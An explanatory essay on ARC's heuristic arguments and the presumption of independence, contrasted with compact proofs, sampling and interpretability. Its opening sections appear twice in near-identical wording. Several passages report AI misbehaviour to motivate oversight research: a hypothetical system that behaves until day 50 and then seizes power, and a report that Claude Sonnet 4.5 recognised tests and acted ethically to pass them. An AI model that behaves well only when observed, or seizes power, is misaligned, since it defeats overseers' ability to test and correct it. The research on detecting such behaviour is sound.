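# Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence as a standard for explaining neural networks

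## Estimating by argument instead of by proof or by trial

A heuristic argument is deductive reasoning that ends in an estimate instead of a theorem. The person making it works out how a quantity arises, treats the parts of the calculation as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and reaches a best guess that a later argument may overturn. Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned like this, mostly by intuition. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed to make the practice precise enough for a computer to carry out. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human intent. Their eventual aim was to explain what neural networks do.

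For this purpose, a neural network is a function that takes an input x, does arithmetic with numbers called weights, and returns an output. The developer has every weight on disk but doesn't know how the function behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Many questions about that behavior are questions about an average. Let f(x) equal 1 when the network answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then E[f(x)], the average over some stated distribution of inputs, is the network's accuracy. If f(x) instead equals 1 when a second program, a detector, classes the network's output as catastrophic, and 0 otherwise, then E[f(x)] is the probability of a catastrophe. ARC's researchers put the problem this way in a 2025 progress report, *Competing with sampling*.

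The weights and the input distribution fix this average completely, but a network that reads only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to run one by one. One alternative is to prove a bound, for example that the accuracy is at least 90 percent. Another is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on a few thousand randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Sampling neither requires nor produces any understanding of f, yet almost everything people know about the behaviour of large networks comes from running them.

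The remaining option is deduction, in which one starts from how the inputs vary and tries to work out how the values in the network's first layer vary, then those in the second, and so on until one has an estimate of the average output. This is still only a goal for the large networks in use today. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. Anyone can feed it randomly generated mathematics problems and measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the arithmetic inside it.

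### The presumption of independence

Deduction of this kind soon requires estimating products. Suppose a calculation has estimates for the averages of two quantities, X and Y, and next needs the average of XY. In general, this differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, which may be infeasible to find. The presumption of independence is the default of estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] until someone gives a reason to think that X and Y are correlated. For events, it means multiplying the probabilities. The modest case for it is that someone who must give an estimate, and knows nothing about how X and Y are related, has no reason to guess above or below E[X]E[Y].

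Christiano and colleagues illustrate the presumption of independence with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. By the prime number theorem, a random integer x up to some large N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of x + 2. If we presume these two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get about 1/ln² N for the chance that both numbers are prime, and so about N/ln² N for the expected number of pairs up to N. This expected number grows without limit as N does. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

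The estimated count is somewhat too low. If x is a prime above 2, then x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. That doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 reduces it. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, but if x is a prime above 3, then x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance, so the estimate shrinks by a factor of 3/4. Each larger prime brings a smaller correction of the same sort. The corrections from 3 upwards multiply to 0.660, and doubling that gives 1.32, so the final estimate is about 30 percent higher than the original. It appears to agree with actual counts of twin primes, but without a proof nobody can rule out some further relation that would change it completely.

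Such an estimate can miss by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts roughly one twin pair, but the interval holds four, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009, which is high but not alarming. A more serious miss comes from a relation that the argument left out. The same reasoning applied to pairs of the form (x, x + 1) gives the same estimate, N/ln² N, and the same probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for an overlooked relation. Christiano and colleagues call such an estimate defeasible, meaning that it stays open to revision no matter how certain it seems.

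The structure in Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ is harder to spot than parity. For a fixed a, each b from 1 to a gives one number aⁿ + bⁿ. These numbers all lie in an interval of length aⁿ, which also contains a number of perfect nth powers proportional to a. If the two sets fall independently, the expected number of coincidences is roughly proportional to 1/aⁿ⁻². Summed over every a, this stays finite for n = 4 and above, and the first estimate of the chance that n = 4 has any solution is 2.8 percent. For n = 3 the sum grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the heuristic makes a solution practically certain and predicts about three below a million. A search finds none, which is only mildly suspicious on its own, since the estimate gave that outcome a 5 percent chance. However, a careful analysis shows that every large solution for n = 3 would have to arise from smaller ones by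 a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

I don't think the cubic case discredits the method, since the same heuristic has also been right where a great mathematician was wrong.

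## Estimating by argument instead of by proof or by trial

A heuristic argument is deductive reasoning that ends in an estimate instead of a theorem. The person making it works through how a quantity arises, treats the parts of the calculation as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and reaches a best guess that a later argument may overturn. Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned this way, mostly by intuition. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed to make the practice precise enough for a computer to carry out. Their eventual aim was to explain what neural networks do. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human intent.

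For this purpose, a neural network is a function that takes an input x, does arithmetic on it with numbers called weights, and returns an output. The developer has all the weights but doesn't know how the function behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Many questions about that behavior can be written as questions about an average. If f(x) is 1 when the network answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then E[f(x)], the average over some stated distribution of inputs, is the network's accuracy. If f(x) is instead 1 when a second program, a detector, classes the network's output as catastrophic, and 0 otherwise, then E[f(x)] is the probability of a catastrophe. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from ARC, frames the problem this way.

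The weights and the input distribution determine this average, but a network that reads only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to run and average. One alternative is to prove a theorem about the average, for example that the accuracy is at least 90 percent. Another is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on a few thousand random inputs and averaging the results. Almost everything people know about the behaviour of large networks comes from running them. Sampling neither requires nor produces any understanding of f.

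The remaining option is to estimate the average output by deduction. Knowing how the inputs vary, one can try to work out how the values in the network's first layer vary, then those in the second, and so on up to the output. For the large networks in use today, this is still an aspiration. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. Anyone can give it randomly generated mathematics problems and measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the arithmetic inside the model.

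### The presumption of independence

Deduction of this kind soon requires the average of a product. Suppose we have estimates for the averages of two quantities, X and Y, and need the average of XY. In general, this differs from the product of their averages by the covariance, which may be infeasible to find. The presumption of independence is the default of estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] until someone gives a reason to think that X and Y are correlated. For events, it means multiplying their probabilities. The modest case for this default is that someone who must give an estimate, and knows nothing about how X and Y are related, has no reason to guess higher or lower than E[X]E[Y].

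Christiano and colleagues illustrate the presumption of independence with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a heuristic argument can estimate how many there are up to some large N. By the prime number theorem, a random integer x up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of x + 2. If we presume that these two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities. The chance that both numbers are prime is then about 1/ln² N, and the expected number of pairs is about N/ln² N, which grows without limit as N does. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

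This estimate is somewhat too low. If x is a prime above 2, then x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 reduces it: a random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. Each larger prime brings a similar but smaller correction. The corrections from 3 upwards multiply to 0.660, which together with the doubling makes the estimate 1.32 times its original value. The corrected estimate appears to agree with actual counts, but without a proof nobody can rule out some further relation that would change it completely.

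Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts roughly one twin pair, and the interval holds four, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009, which is high but not enough to be a concern. A more serious error arises when the argument leaves out a relation. The same reasoning applied to pairs of the form (x, x + 1) gives the same estimate of N/ln² N, and the same probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of an overlooked relation. Christiano and colleagues call this reasoning defeasible, meaning that its conclusion stays open to revision however high the probability it assigns.

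The structure in Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ is harder to spot than parity. For a fixed a, letting b run from 1 to a gives a numbers of the form aⁿ + bⁿ, all in an interval of length aⁿ. The number of perfect nth powers in that interval is also roughly proportional to a. If the two sets are independent, the expected number of coincidences is about 1/aⁿ⁻², up to a constant. Summed over all a, this is finite for n ≥ 4, and the first estimate of the chance that n = 4 has any solution is 2.8 percent. For n = 3 the sum grows without bound, though extremely slowly, so the heuristic implies that a solution is practically certain and that about three should exist below a million. A search finds none, which is only mildly suspicious on its own, since the heuristic gives that outcome a 5 percent chance. However, a careful analysis shows that every large solution for n = 3 would have to arise from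 smaller ones by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

The same heuristic gives the right answer in another case, however. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory at random and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They advise against taking the figure too seriously. They are right, because without formal rules nobody can tell how often an equally convincing argument would support a false claim.

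The method also applies to circuits. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, is a long fixed circuit with 256 output bits, and the method can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input makes it return all zeros. If we treat the inputs to each operation as independent, essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A given input then produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Since there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. This example is closer to a neural network than the primes are, because SHA-256 is a definite computation that we can inspect but that has far too many inputs to enumerate.

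### Heuristic estimators

A formal version needs a rule for revising an estimate when new arguments arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, use a toy sum to show how they want such an estimate to change. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any root is computed, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Computing √101 = 10.049875… shows that its sixth digit is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which returns the estimate to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true total, 78. An argument can also change the estimate without settling a digit. If it narrowed a digit down to 5, 6,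 7 or 8, that digit's share of the estimate would rise from 4.5 to 6.5.

Nothing in this sum is random. Y is always 78, and 90 is a sensible guess for someone who has not done the arithmetic. The 5 changed only its own term, raising the deductive estimate by half a point, because the digit of √101 is no reason to think differently about the digit of √102. Someone sampling digits, with that 5 as the only observation so far, would treat it as typical and guess 100 for the total.

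A heuristic estimator is a general algorithm for this kind of estimation, written G for "guesser". It takes a formal expression Y for a number and a set of arguments π about Y, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | π). In the example, G returns 90 with no arguments and 90.5 when given the calculation of √101. The 2022 paper used a symbol modelled on the one for expected values; the 2024 paper switched to G to stress that heuristic estimates and expected values are similar but not the same.

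Among existing programs, G is most like a proof verifier, which takes a formal statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof holds. Neither invents arguments. A mathematician or a search program has to supply them, and G's estimate is only as good as the arguments it is given. But G always returns a number, whereas a verifier gives no verdict on a statement without a valid proof. G also has to accept a whole set of arguments, because one person may have a sound reason for a high estimate and another a sound reason for a low one, and the estimate should reflect both. A verifier needs only one valid proof to settle a question. If π contains a proof that Y lies between two bounds, G(Y | π) should also lie between them, and in this sense G would generalise a verifier. G is so far hypothetical. In 2022 its proposers knew of no algorithm with the handful of formal properties they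 wanted.

ARC later gave a starker example of how such an estimator differs from sampling. Suppose a crude argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the estimator then checks a hundred inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. According to ARC, a deductive estimator should return 100/2ⁿ for a network with n-bit inputs, because it counts the hundred inputs it has checked, and those checks give no structural reason to change the estimate for the others. An estimator that could never do better than this would be useless. ARC argues that when a network really does return 1 on every input, a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimator will output 1 once it has the explanation. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the claim that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

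### Why an alignment group wanted this, and what it calls it

Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not claim that the presumption itself was new. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in nearly the same form in a 2012 blog post, and they cite Harald Cramér's 1936 model, which treats the primes as a random set that contains each integer x with probability 1/ln x. They wanted one general procedure to replace the many separate models that number theorists apply by informal judgement.

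Christiano and colleagues were motivated by machine learning. Developers choose and vet networks by running them on examples, which reveals little about failures too rare to turn up, behavior on unfamiliar inputs, or whether a network gives good answers for an unexpected reason. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs, but an argument from structure can sometimes do it with little computation. Christiano and colleagues also describe a network that might predict a smiling face on a camera feed because it predicts a smiling person in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. The output is the same in both cases. They add that using heuristic arguments for either problem is not straightforward.

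Xu discussed a harder version when Daniel Filan interviewed him in 2023. Filan imagined a system that plans to behave until day 50 and then seize power. Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days, so the system behaves well in every training sample. But any argument for why it behaves well in training has to rely on its date check always giving the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, and a monitor could raise an alarm without knowing what the system is about to do. Xu conceded that the same monitor might also raise an alarm over a harmless novelty, such as a new calendar year.

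Jenner's *ARC paper* (2022), an outside summary, places heuristic arguments somewhere between formal verification and interpretability, which tries to make a network's workings understandable to people. A machine should be able to check these arguments, but they don't have to be readable by humans or provide certainty.

ARC has changed its terms since then, which makes its writings harder to follow. In June 2024, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* made "heuristic explanation" the main term and used "heuristic argument" only occasionally. "Heuristic explanation" now covered the estimate as well as the reasoning behind it. That October, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described even the 2022 paper as a search for a formal notion of heuristic explanations. Since 2025, ARC has mostly used the word "mechanistic", as in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations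 of random products* (2026). A mechanistic estimate is the number that a heuristic argument produces.

The goal changed along with the name, from building an all-purpose estimator with the right formal properties to the concrete one of competing with sampling. The methods still have some continuity. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper on simple layered networks with random weights, takes its central technique from an appendix to the 2022 paper. The word "mechanistic" still has no clear definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay from ARC, acknowledges this and instead uses a working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

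## Other standards: proof, sampling and human understanding

Heuristic arguments are an alternative to three older ways of justifying trust in a neural network. The most demanding of these is formal proof, and ARC has funded some work on it.

### Proof

A proof covers every input, including those nobody tested. Most earlier proofs about neural networks were local, showing for example that a small change to one given input can't change the answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought to bound a network's accuracy over its whole input distribution, using an understanding of how the network does its task to shorten the proof.

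Jason Gross and his colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Across 151 networks with different random starting points, the average accuracy was 99.92 percent. A computer can test all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, in about a minute. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross estimated that testing every input for twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

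Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a written argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short and applies to every network of the same design, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on every input is a very long proof that gives the exact accuracy. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no computation. A compact proof is much shorter than the full check and still gives a useful bound.

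The networks used a simple method. A transformer's attention mechanism sets the weight on each number in the input, and in these networks the weight grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size. The network then copied the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies that used knowledge of this method to different degrees, including the full check, which uses none of it.

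| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the full check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the mixed inputs made from them. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, for example, checking inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12 is enough. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is. According to Gross, the proof requires only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number.

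The next reduction in computation lowers the provable accuracy much more. A sub-cubic proof uses too little computation to cover every combination of three numbers, so it handles parts of the network separately and assumes the worst case for each. These worst cases may occur on different inputs, so adding them can give a total that no real input produces. Some sub-cubic strategies could prove an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent.

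### Why the bounds become loose

The hardest problem comes from parts of the network that have no particular function. In these transformers, the attention weights come from a product of four matrices. This product has one dominant direction, which encodes the size of each number and is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like random noise, and Gross thinks deleting it would slightly improve the network. But the noise isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it does no harm.

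Suppose a calculation adds 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10 in size, and a proof that hasn't examined the signs must allow for this. Someone who presumes the signs are independent would expect a total of about 0.3 in size. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of the resulting errors, their bound on the error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made their bound on accuracy useless.

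In this small network, one can multiply the matrices and inspect the result. A larger network has nonlinear operations between the matrices, and Gross told Filan that checking all the ways these might interact becomes equivalent to running the network on every input. Gross and his colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. In his slides, *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, he asks whether anyone wants an explanation of this noise.

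As of 2025, Gross still hadn't found anything he considered a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress noise that serves no function. Some noise can't be suppressed because it comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere in the network. For this noise, he proposed replacing random arrangements with systematic ones that are easier to bound. Another project used crosscoders, which describe the activity in all of a network's layers at once as a short list of active features. The proof would start from the assumption that this description is exact, then bound the error one feature at a time instead of one input at a time. It would also have to bound how pairs of features interact, which would take roughly the compute of one run multiplied by the square of the number of features.

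Gross first wanted proofs for their guarantees, but guarantees are very hard to get, and by then he valued proofs more as a way of grading explanations. When an AI system claims to have explained another network, people have trouble judging the explanation. A proof is harder to fake, since anyone can check its length and the tightness of its bound. The results on the small transformers support this use. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the simplified account matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

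This claim seems better supported for now. The proofs cover one-layer networks without the multilayer perceptrons found in ordinary language models, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

### Sampling

Sampling is the right way to estimate a network's ordinary accuracy. It works on any system you can run, and its precision doesn't depend on the number of weights or possible inputs. For one of the transformers above, 10,000 random inputs, fewer than one in a thousand of those possible, would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 99.92 percent to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. None of the compact proofs comes close to this precision.

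Rare failures are much more expensive. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that N runs produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, because a clean record would be even less likely for any larger p. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

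p ≈ 3/N.

Three thousand runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Even a rate just under one in a million may be too high for a widely used system, because a model that answers 100 million requests a day would then fail almost a hundred times a day.

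The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where this mattered. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then found and subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. The measured rate rose to about 8 percent, although the subtraction only partly removed the awareness.

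Thirty-six runs without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 8 percent with 95 percent confidence. But no number of clean runs on the original tests would have revealed the problem here, because the result held only for those tests. Xu's example of a system that behaves well until day 50 is a more extreme case. The 8 percent figure also came from sampling, but only after someone had intervened inside the model.

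Another approach is to sample a network's weights. Filan asked Gross why he didn't compute a random selection of the entries in the troublesome matrix product and infer from them that the rest were small. Gross thought this could be very promising and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He had started with proofs because the rules for combining them are settled, whereas a sampling argument requires working out which samples are independent, which isn't obvious when several paths through a network share the same matrices.

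### Accounts that people can read

Interpretability researchers want more than a number, and in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for their most ambitious goal, a full understanding of how networks work. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information and may give a misleading picture. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and often exposes mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks this kind of understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming against its developers. He also expects knowledge of why a safety method works to carry over better to future models, or at least to give some warning before the method fails.

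People can test such an account by intervening in the network. If it attributes a behaviour to a small circuit, researchers can replace all activity outside the circuit with its average value and check whether the behaviour persists. If it describes when an internal feature is active, they can replace the feature's real activity with what the description predicts. Gao cites progress on the first kind of test. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer results come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, and Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

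Gao was partly responding to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had announced a few days earlier that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers taking this approach start from a concrete safety problem, choose a measurable task to stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's activity into many simple features, with only a few active at a time. It improved their standard technical scores but couldn't say what the scores meant. It had also predicted that detectors built from such features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method was a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

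DeepMind's team considers the ambitious programme one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. Robert Wiblin went further when he introduced an interview with the team's Neel Nanda, saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead."

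The comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* show that much of the disagreement is about how science progresses. One commenter argued that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what his theory would be good for. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to the middle ground between understanding the model and improving the metric, and tells researchers to commit to one or the other.

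A commenter on Gao's post raised a more basic problem, which is that AI systems contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this, because a complete answer would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the system that could change it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes to leave the full understanding to a second AI system. Researchers would train this assistant to predict what a network will do from its internal activity, and force its knowledge through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Its answers would often be claims people could test, such as a prediction of what happens when a particular neuron is switched off. People would still have to understand the answers, but not the network as a whole.

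### ARC's replies

ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, mainly because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. A heuristic argument would likewise treat the noise in a network as random. Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, drafted such an argument for the same transformers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

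That comparison somewhat favors the estimates. A lower bound can fall below the true value but never above it, whereas an estimate can miss in either direction. Still, the result suggests that an estimate can be useful despite noise that would ruin a proof. Gross and colleagues had also suggested relaxing the worst-case treatment of errors to a typical-case one. Gross told Filan that he pictures heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network combined with default assumptions about the rest, though he added that this is not ARC's view.

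ARC also points out that interpretability researchers already make such assumptions. When they explain how a neuron that detects curves in an image feeds a later one, they assume that no third neuron cancels out the first. But language models do contain parts that counteract others. Some attention heads, called negative heads, work against the answer that other heads favour. Networks also show self-repair, in which other parts compensate when a researcher disables one. The commenter who doubted that people could fully understand an AI system had once been more hopeful about heuristic arguments, and named these two effects as the reason they are hard to make in practice. ARC's method allows for such discoveries, but an estimate is trustworthy only if someone has searched thoroughly for these effects.

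ARC argues that a network's structure can reveal what no feasible number of runs would. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Certifying this by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ runs without a catastrophe, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from a few million runs and multiply them. The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause always produces all three together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The advantage over sampling is also mostly hypothetical for now, because ARC says in *AlgZoo* (2026) that merely matching sampling on a trained network of 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

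ARC differs from interpretability researchers on whether people have to understand the explanation. It wrote in 2025 that an explanation may be as large as the network it explains, and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to use it. In *AlgZoo*, ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

ARC gave its reasons in a long exchange below its 2024 overview of its research. A critic defended what they called "story-centric" interpretability, in which researchers gradually find suitable language for each thing a network does. The critic liked heuristic arguments as a tool but saw little evidence that they could be the foundation for everything else, and compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, simple grids of cells that update by fixed rules. ARC's author replied that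 stories will fail once AI systems have concepts for which people have no words, and that this may already be happening. He also argued that complexity alone doesn't make stories necessary, because a simple automatic procedure trains these networks step by step and a similar procedure might be able to build the explanation. He conceded that his answer didn't fully address the critic's main concern.

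Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, which is different from compressing the network. If a network has 10³⁰ possible inputs, an explanation with as many numbers as the network has weights is still tiny compared with a list of all the outputs. It can therefore account for the behaviour in a way that the list does not, even if nobody can read it. This partly answers the objection that something as large and opaque as the network doesn't deserve to be called an explanation.

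That is enough for someone who only needs the probability of a catastrophe and already trusts the program that decides what counts as one. It doesn't help a developer who gets a high estimate and has to decide what to change, or who suspects that the program's definition of catastrophe leaves something out. They would still need the kind of account Gao wants, at least for the part of the network that produced the high estimate.

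## How a heuristic estimator would work and what it must satisfy

ARC's case against both proof and sampling assumes a working estimator G, which is still hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues suggested first looking for an estimator that works on circuits built from simple gates such as AND, OR and XOR. Even for these circuits, the presumption of independence needs more rules than one might expect.

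### A circuit with three inputs

A circuit takes three fair, independent bits a, b and c as input. One gate computes X = a AND b, a second computes Y = a AND c, and a third computes X AND Y. How often does the third gate output 1?

The simplest method, mean propagation, goes through the gates in order and records one estimate for each, the probability that it outputs 1. It treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. If the inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, the estimate is pq for an AND gate, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for an OR gate, and p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q for an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. In this circuit, X and Y each get 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the last gate gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The method needs one small calculation per gate, whereas trying every input takes 2ⁿ runs for n input bits.

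Both values of 1/4 are exact, but 1/16 is wrong because X and Y both depend on a. Given an argument that identifies this shared bit, the estimator can compute the covariance it had presumed to be zero. If a is 0, X and Y are both 0. If a is 1, X equals b and Y equals c, and each averages 1/2. So for a fixed value of a, X and Y are independent with mean a/2, and their covariance is the variance of a/2. A fair bit has variance 1/4, so a/2 has variance 1/16. The corrected estimate is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is exact because the last gate outputs 1 only when a, b and c are all 1.

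The correction is exact here only because b and c are independent. If they were the outputs of two large circuits, each equal to 1 half the time and with no obvious connection to each other or to a, the same argument would still give 1/8, but only as an estimate that we might have to revise if we found a connection.

A shared input can also make an estimate too high. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, two AND gates with a common input feed an XOR gate. Mean propagation assigns 3/8 to each AND gate and (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 to the output, but the true probability is 16/64. The XOR gate outputs 1 only when the outputs of the AND gates differ, and the common input makes them differ less often than they would if they were independent.

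Tracking how every pair of gates behaves together could avoid such errors, but it wouldn't determine how three gates behave together. Let u and v be fair independent bits, and let w = u XOR v. Any two of these bits are independent, so an estimator that tracks only pairs would keep its default estimate of 1/8 for the chance that all three are 1. The true chance is 0, because w is 0 whenever u and v are both 1. Tracking every group of every size would soon take more computation than running the circuit on all its inputs. The estimator therefore needs arguments that identify the few relations that matter.

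It also needs a rule for combining them, and the most natural rule can give absurd answers. Suppose a number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The events that it is 1, that it is 2 and that it is 3 each have probability 1/4. No two can happen together, so each pair has a covariance of 0 − 1/16 = −1/16. The rule estimates the chance that all three happen by multiplying their probabilities and then adding, for each pair, its covariance times the probability of the third event. This is exact if the three events are related only in pairs. Here it gives 1/64 − 3/64 = −1/32, a negative probability. Cumulant propagation, the best general estimator that Christiano and colleagues had in 2022, extends this rule to larger groups and often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

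### Six properties and one omission

Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties. The first two make G behave like an average. For a constant, G should return that constant. G should also be linear, so that for any numbers s and t

G(sX + tY | π) = s·G(X | π) + t·G(Y | π).

The third property is respect for proofs. For every proof that X is at least 0, there should be a matching argument that keeps G's estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it. Fourth, the estimate of X shouldn't change when someone adds an argument irrelevant to X. Fifth, it shouldn't change when someone repeats or reorders the arguments already in π. The last property is the presumption of independence, under which G(XY | π) should equal G(X | π) × G(Y | π) unless π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

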